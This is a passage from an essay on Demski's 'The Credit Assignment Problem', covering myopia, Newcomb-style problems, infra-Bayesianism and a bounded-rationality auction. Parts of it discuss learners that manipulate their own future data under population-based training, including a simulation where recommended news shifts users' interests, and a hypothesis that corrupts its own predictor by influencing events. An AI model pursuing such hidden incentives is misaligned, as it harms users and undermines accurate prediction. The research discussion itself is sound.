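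His evidence that models lead to myopia is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first holds 1,000 dollars. The second holds a million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. It then knows what the second box holds, so it takes both boxes, because that always adds 1,000 dollars. But the predictor can foresee that this kind of agent takes both, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets 1,000 dollars, whereas an agent that could be relied on to take only the second box would get a million.

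An agent based on logical induction fails in this way. It treats the prediction as a fixed fact, although the prediction depends on how the agent decides. The 2017 post proposes policy selection as a remedy. The agent runs its market only briefly, then uses these early beliefs to choose a rule for acting on what it learns later. If the market has a million stages, for example, the agent might choose its rule at stage 20. A predictor that can run the market to stage 1,000 can reproduce this choice, so the agent does best to choose a rule that takes one box. If the predictor stops at stage 10, the agent may already know the prediction at stage 20, and the problem returns. If the agent chooses much earlier, its beliefs are too crude to be useful. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" and says every version of it fails on some problem.

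One failure, even by such a general learner, is weak evidence for a claim about all models. The claim that learning to act needs a model is also doubtful, because REINFORCE needs one only if the choice of how fast credit fades counts as a model. If it does count, the argument holds only if even this slight assumption leads to myopia.

REINFORCE does turn out to be myopic, however. Suppose the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking one box, but not which choice it will make, and puts p million dollars in the second box. At p = 0.5 the learner gets 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. With the same kind of single-parameter policy as in the earlier example of REINFORCE, its average update is

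0.5 × 500,000 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 501,000 × 0.5 = −250,

so it becomes less likely to take one box. The expected reward is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), whose true slope is +249,750. The learner's update misses almost all of this because it credits the choice and ignores the effect of p on the predictor. Demski had made a similar remark to Shah about the episodic version, whose episodes are themselves a form of myopia. REINFORCE thus damages the argument for the conjecture without being a counterexample to the conjecture.

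### A test of myopic training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners exploit their influence on their own future data. In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce the next one.

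In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperation yields more reward in the long run, but defection always yields more in the current round. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round's reward, so it passes if it consistently defects.

Ordinary gradient descent passed, as Demski's account of prediction implies it should. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, many learners failed, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Q-learning also failed the second test in some cases.

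A commenter on Demski's posts predicted in 2019 that evolutionary methods would favour manipulation, but withdrew the claim when Demski pointed out that the whole population would share the benefit. Krueger and colleagues show that the outcome depends on this sharing. When each learner stays in its own copy of the environment, it keeps the benefit of its manipulation and is more likely to be copied. When they rotated the learners through the copies at every step, the learners passed both tests. The rotation didn't work well in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

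These results support Demski's view that simple training rewards myopia by default, but they also show that an outer loop can unintentionally undo that myopia. They don't refute his conjecture, because the outer loop only lengthens the period over which the learner benefits from its influence.

Myopic training also doesn't have to produce short-sighted behaviour. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The agent can learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but it has no incentive to pursue plans whose value the overseer can't see. The overseer is still a separate predictor in Demski's sense.

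## The 2019 Review and later agent-foundations work

LessWrong's moderators announced their review of the year's posts on 1 December 2020 in *The LessWrong 2019 Review*. They waited a year so that readers could judge which posts had stayed useful after the first excitement. They wanted to reward authors, choose essays for a book, and find out what the community thought of each post. They also wanted authors to clean up ideas that had "turned out to be important but badly presented". The plan had three phases:

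- **Nominations, 1 to 14 December.** Anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate a post.
- **Reviews, 14 December to 11 January.** Any user could review a post that had at least two nominations, or put questions to its author.
- **Voting, 11 to 25 January.** Users who had registered before 2019 could vote on posts with at least one review. Each voter had 500 points, and every further vote for the same post cost more than the one before.

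Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts. The moderators gave more weight to the votes of the 61 people with at least 1,000 karma, a score based on upvotes from other users. In that group's ranking, *The Credit Assignment Problem* tied for 52nd place, far outside the top 15 that the moderators highlighted. Two related posts by Demski ranked much higher. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose answers change the world, came third, and *Selection vs Control* tied for 11th. The parable is also about partial agency, so the essay's low rank probably doesn't reflect what voters thought of its subject.

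### What readers valued

A moderator had earlier "curated" the essay (featured it for all readers). In the curation notice, posted in the comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the moderator praised the essay for making them curious about many parts of the world, and praised Demski's long replies to questions. They also warned that the essay refers to so many advanced concepts that even readers with a strong background in AI alignment might give up. The moderator later wrote that most of these points still held and that credit assignment remained a useful way to look at many problems.

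Another participant understood the general outline but not the parts that seemed to interest Demski most. This reader had mainly used the idea to think about dysfunctional organisations, and asked whether the ideas about myopia and partial agency had "panned out" after a year. Demski did not answer in the thread.

Demski reviewed the essay himself. He thought people had nominated it for the introductory material, which he had written quickly to get to his main point, the gradient gap. He said he would rewrite it significantly if it got into the book, and that a better version would discuss credit assignment algorithms more. He had already suspected this mismatch between readers' interests and his main point when a reader complained that the essay wasn't about what its title suggested. In another comment, he said the framing around credit assignment had come to him very late.

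No one in these comments examines the argument for the gradient gap. The vote therefore shows that readers found credit assignment a useful idea, but it is poor evidence about whether learning to act needs a separate predictor.

### The revision and the book

Byrnes's comment preserves a passage of the original essay in which Demski gives one reason that learning to act is harder: a learner sees the result of the action it took but not of the alternatives. In the revised version, Demski adds that the learner doesn't know which of its actions to credit, and concedes that policy-gradient methods ease both difficulties. The whole passage on those methods is also new, since Demski introduces it as a response to comments on "the original version".

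He probably made these changes in 2021. The revised text mentions "InfraBayes", a name that came into use in August 2020, and during the Review he still spoke of rewriting as something he would do later. The book came out in December 2021. The revision adds one family of algorithms but keeps the quick history of the field, so it is more modest than the rewrite he had described.

The Review led to *The Engines of Cognition*, a collection of four small volumes called *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*. Demski's essay is in *Modularity*, which is about structures built from parts with simple interfaces. William Gasarch, a theoretical computer scientist, counts 59 essays in his *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, so a post ranked about 52nd could still be included.

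Gasarch rates each essay excellent, good or "meh", and he rates Demski's "meh". He agrees that credit assignment is an important problem and finds some good ideas in the essay, but thinks it then "goes off topic and is too long". The part he calls off topic is presumably the part Demski considered the point. Gasarch is impatient with most of the AI essays in the collection and wants their authors to try their ideas out instead of discussing them. He admits that the fault may be his, since he doesn't work on AI.

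People have continued to cite *The Credit Assignment Problem*. In August 2026 its page listed 25 incoming links, the most recent from an 18 March 2026 comment on Zach Stein-Perlman's shortform page.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

In the comments, Demski wrote, "My contention is that rationality should be about the update process." He meant that a theory of rationality should describe how an agent improves, not only what a perfect agent looks like. He compared this to evolutionary game theory, which studies how players reach an equilibrium by copying successful strategies, whereas older game theory only identifies the equilibria.

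Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, offered a theory that might meet this demand. Demski had complained that a two-level learner pursues accuracy in its beliefs but utility in its actions. Kosoy replied that for her agents "this separation doesn't exist", because the rule for updating their beliefs depends on the utility function and even on the policy. She later admitted that she had been somewhat confused about the right rule, and posted a corrected one. She and Alexander Appel developed the approach into infra-Bayesianism, which they presented on LessWrong in 2020. Her work on it had begun before Demski's essay, so although the two are related, neither came from the other.

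An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. Kosoy allows incomplete hypotheses, such as "every second bit is zero", which leaves the other bits unspecified. This hypothesis stands for the set of all environments that fit it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments. The version in the comments, her fuzzy beliefs, also lets an environment belong to the set to some degree.

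A small invented example shows how goals get into the beliefs. An agent is in one of two worlds and has no probabilities for them. In both worlds a light turns red or green with equal chance. If it turns green, the agent gets 1 in world 1 and nothing in world 2. If it turns red, the agent bets on which world it is in, and a correct bet pays 1. Before it sees the light, its prospects are:

| Bet if red | Expected reward in world 1 | Expected reward in world 2 | Worst case |
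|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to bet on world 2. Now the light turns red. This is no evidence about the worlds, since red was equally likely in both, and an agent that applied the worst-case rule afresh would value either bet at 0. It would have no reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. Let h(f, g) be the worst-case expected reward, seen from before the light, if the agent gets f after red and g after green. After red, the value of f is

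[ h(f, g) − h(0, g) ] / [ h(1, g) − h(0, g) ].

For the bet on world 2 this is (0.5 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 1, and for the bet on world 1 it is 0. If green had paid nothing in either world, both values would be 0. The agent's beliefs after red therefore depend on what it would have received after green. If it also has a choice to make after green, those beliefs depend on its policy there.

This removes the barrier between goals and beliefs without leading to wishful thinking. The agent uses a fixed formula that gives more weight to the world in which it is badly off, which keeps it to its earlier plan. Kosoy has merged the two aims that Demski wanted to merge, but she hasn't shown how to learn to act without a model, because the agent still works out its policy from hypotheses about the environment.

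The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the agent's reward and what the best policy for the true hypothesis would get. In Kosoy's definition, an agent learns a collection of hypotheses if its regret under each of them goes to zero as it gives more and more weight to distant rewards. The true environment must fit at least one hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the environment undescribed. This is a much weaker assumption than AIXI's. But some collections can't be learned. For example, if an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, no policy has low regret both when the left door is better and when the right one is. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove limits on regret for a broad class of problems with incomplete hypotheses.

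Kosoy also wrote that such agents "automatically solve all Newcomb-like decision problems". In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers a world where the predictor expects one box and a world where it expects two. Kosoy and Appel stipulate an infinite reward for proving the predictor wrong, so a world with a false prediction is never the worst case. The worst case is then $1,000 for taking both boxes and $1 million for taking one, so the agent takes one.

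"All" is too strong. Suppose the agent can see into the second box, and the predictor puts a million dollars in it only if the agent would leave the 1,000 dollars behind after seeing it full. If the box is empty, the agent can never prove the predictor wrong. That world therefore stays the worst case for every policy, and the agent has no reason to adopt the policy that would get it the million. A small chance of finding the box full regardless of the prediction would solve this.

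Even so, the ordinary Newcomb case counts against Demski's claim that models always lead to myopia, because the agent has a model and still considers how its policy affects the predictor. His own example involved agents and predictors with limited computing power, which the basic theory leaves out.

### An auction for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, considers an agent with limited computing power. The agent faces a series of decisions, which can include bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. Each time, it chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

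In this theory a hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward for it. It doesn't have to describe the environment. An agent is rational with respect to a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can run quickly, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

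The first condition stops the agent from ignoring good advice by claiming it is already doing better. The second stops it from permanently dismissing a hypothesis after a few unlucky tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, and a decision proceeds as follows:

1. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance.
2. Each bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if it can't afford that much.
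3. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose option A always yields a reward of 0.6 and option B always yields 0.4. An accurate hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.6, an overpromising one recommends B and promises 0.9, and each starts with 1 in its account. In the first round the overpromising hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.9 and receives 0.4, which leaves it with 0.5. In the second round it can bid only 0.5, so the accurate hypothesis wins, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. The overpromising hypothesis can't win again until its allowances raise its balance above 0.6, and when it does win, it loses at least another 0.2.

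Accounts never go below zero, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances the hypotheses have received. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(2^i × t) in round t, the total across all hypotheses grows only as fast as the logarithm of t, and the average overestimate approaches zero. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount over time. If it keeps being outbid despite promising more, it must have lost all that money in tests, as the second condition requires.

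This theory is the closest of those here to the single process that Demski wanted. One auction produces both the estimates and the choices, only rewards determine which hypotheses gain influence, and no predictor needs protection. The auction is very similar to Holland's market of rules, except in what happens to a winning bid. Holland's system gives it to the rules that acted on the step before, which is how parasites profit, while in the auction nobody receives it, so parasites can't profit this way.

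The drawback is that the winning hypothesis receives only the reward of its own round. If its choice produces a reward twenty rounds later, the winner of that later round gets the credit. The theory thus closes the gap between prediction and action but does not address the problem of matching rewards to earlier actions.

This makes any agent that meets the definition myopic. Suppose that in every round the agent can take an amount q or the larger amount q + 0.1, and that q is 0.9 times the share of the last hundred rounds in which it took the smaller amount. Always taking the smaller amount would earn 0.9 per round. But a hypothesis that recommends the larger amount and promises exactly q + 0.1 is always correct, so the agent can't keep estimating less than that. Its estimates also can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must take the larger amount in almost every round, and its reward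 falls to 0.1.

An agent that is rational in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense does well in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees each individual choice. The hypothesis that recommends taking one box and predicts a million dollars is right, while one that recommends taking both and predicts more than 1,000 dollars is wrong. For games between several such agents, they prove a folk theorem, which allows many different outcomes, so the agents can learn to cooperate but don't have to.

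### Demski's later posts

In *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction* (February 2020), which links to the essay, Demski examines the half of the learner that he had earlier treated as unproblematic. He begins with a gene that poisons the air for a whole species but harms its carriers slightly less than the others. Natural selection favours the gene even if the species dies out. Bayesian updating has the same weakness, because it rewards a hypothesis for predicting better than its rivals rather than for making the whole system accurate.

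Suppose a predictor gives two hypotheses equal weight, and each would assign the next observation a probability of 0.9. One of them can influence events, perhaps because people act on the predictor's forecasts, and it brings about a different observation, to which it assigns 0.6 and the other hypothesis 0.3. The predictor's probability for what happens drops from 0.9 to 0.45, but the weight of the hypothesis that interfered rises from a half to two thirds. A hypothesis can therefore corrupt the predictor that contains it, even if no reward ever reaches the predictor. This undermines the essay's picture of an "incorruptible" predictor wherever predictions affect the world.

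By 2021 Demski had also changed his view of model-free learning. In a discussion of predictive coding, he no longer insisted that model-free methods contain a hidden model. He called policy gradient the most extremely model-free method and said that it doesn't need episodes. He wrote that model-free learning solves the credit assignment problem "without forming a specific causal model of the environment" by spreading credit broadly, much as a company might give stock options to everyone.

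His more recent posts are about what feedback can correct. *Complete Feedback* (2024) contrasts reinforcement learning, where the learner observes only rewards and sensory data, with a system whose trainer can correct any of its judgements. In a logical inductor, for example, the trainer could add any trader to the market. *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (2025) argues that predictions and evidence need not be different kinds of things, since both can work like bids in a market. Both posts unify parts of the predictor but leave the step from prediction to action unchanged. *Understanding Trust*, also from 2025, likewise starts with agents that already have beliefs and goals, and examines whether they would keep them.
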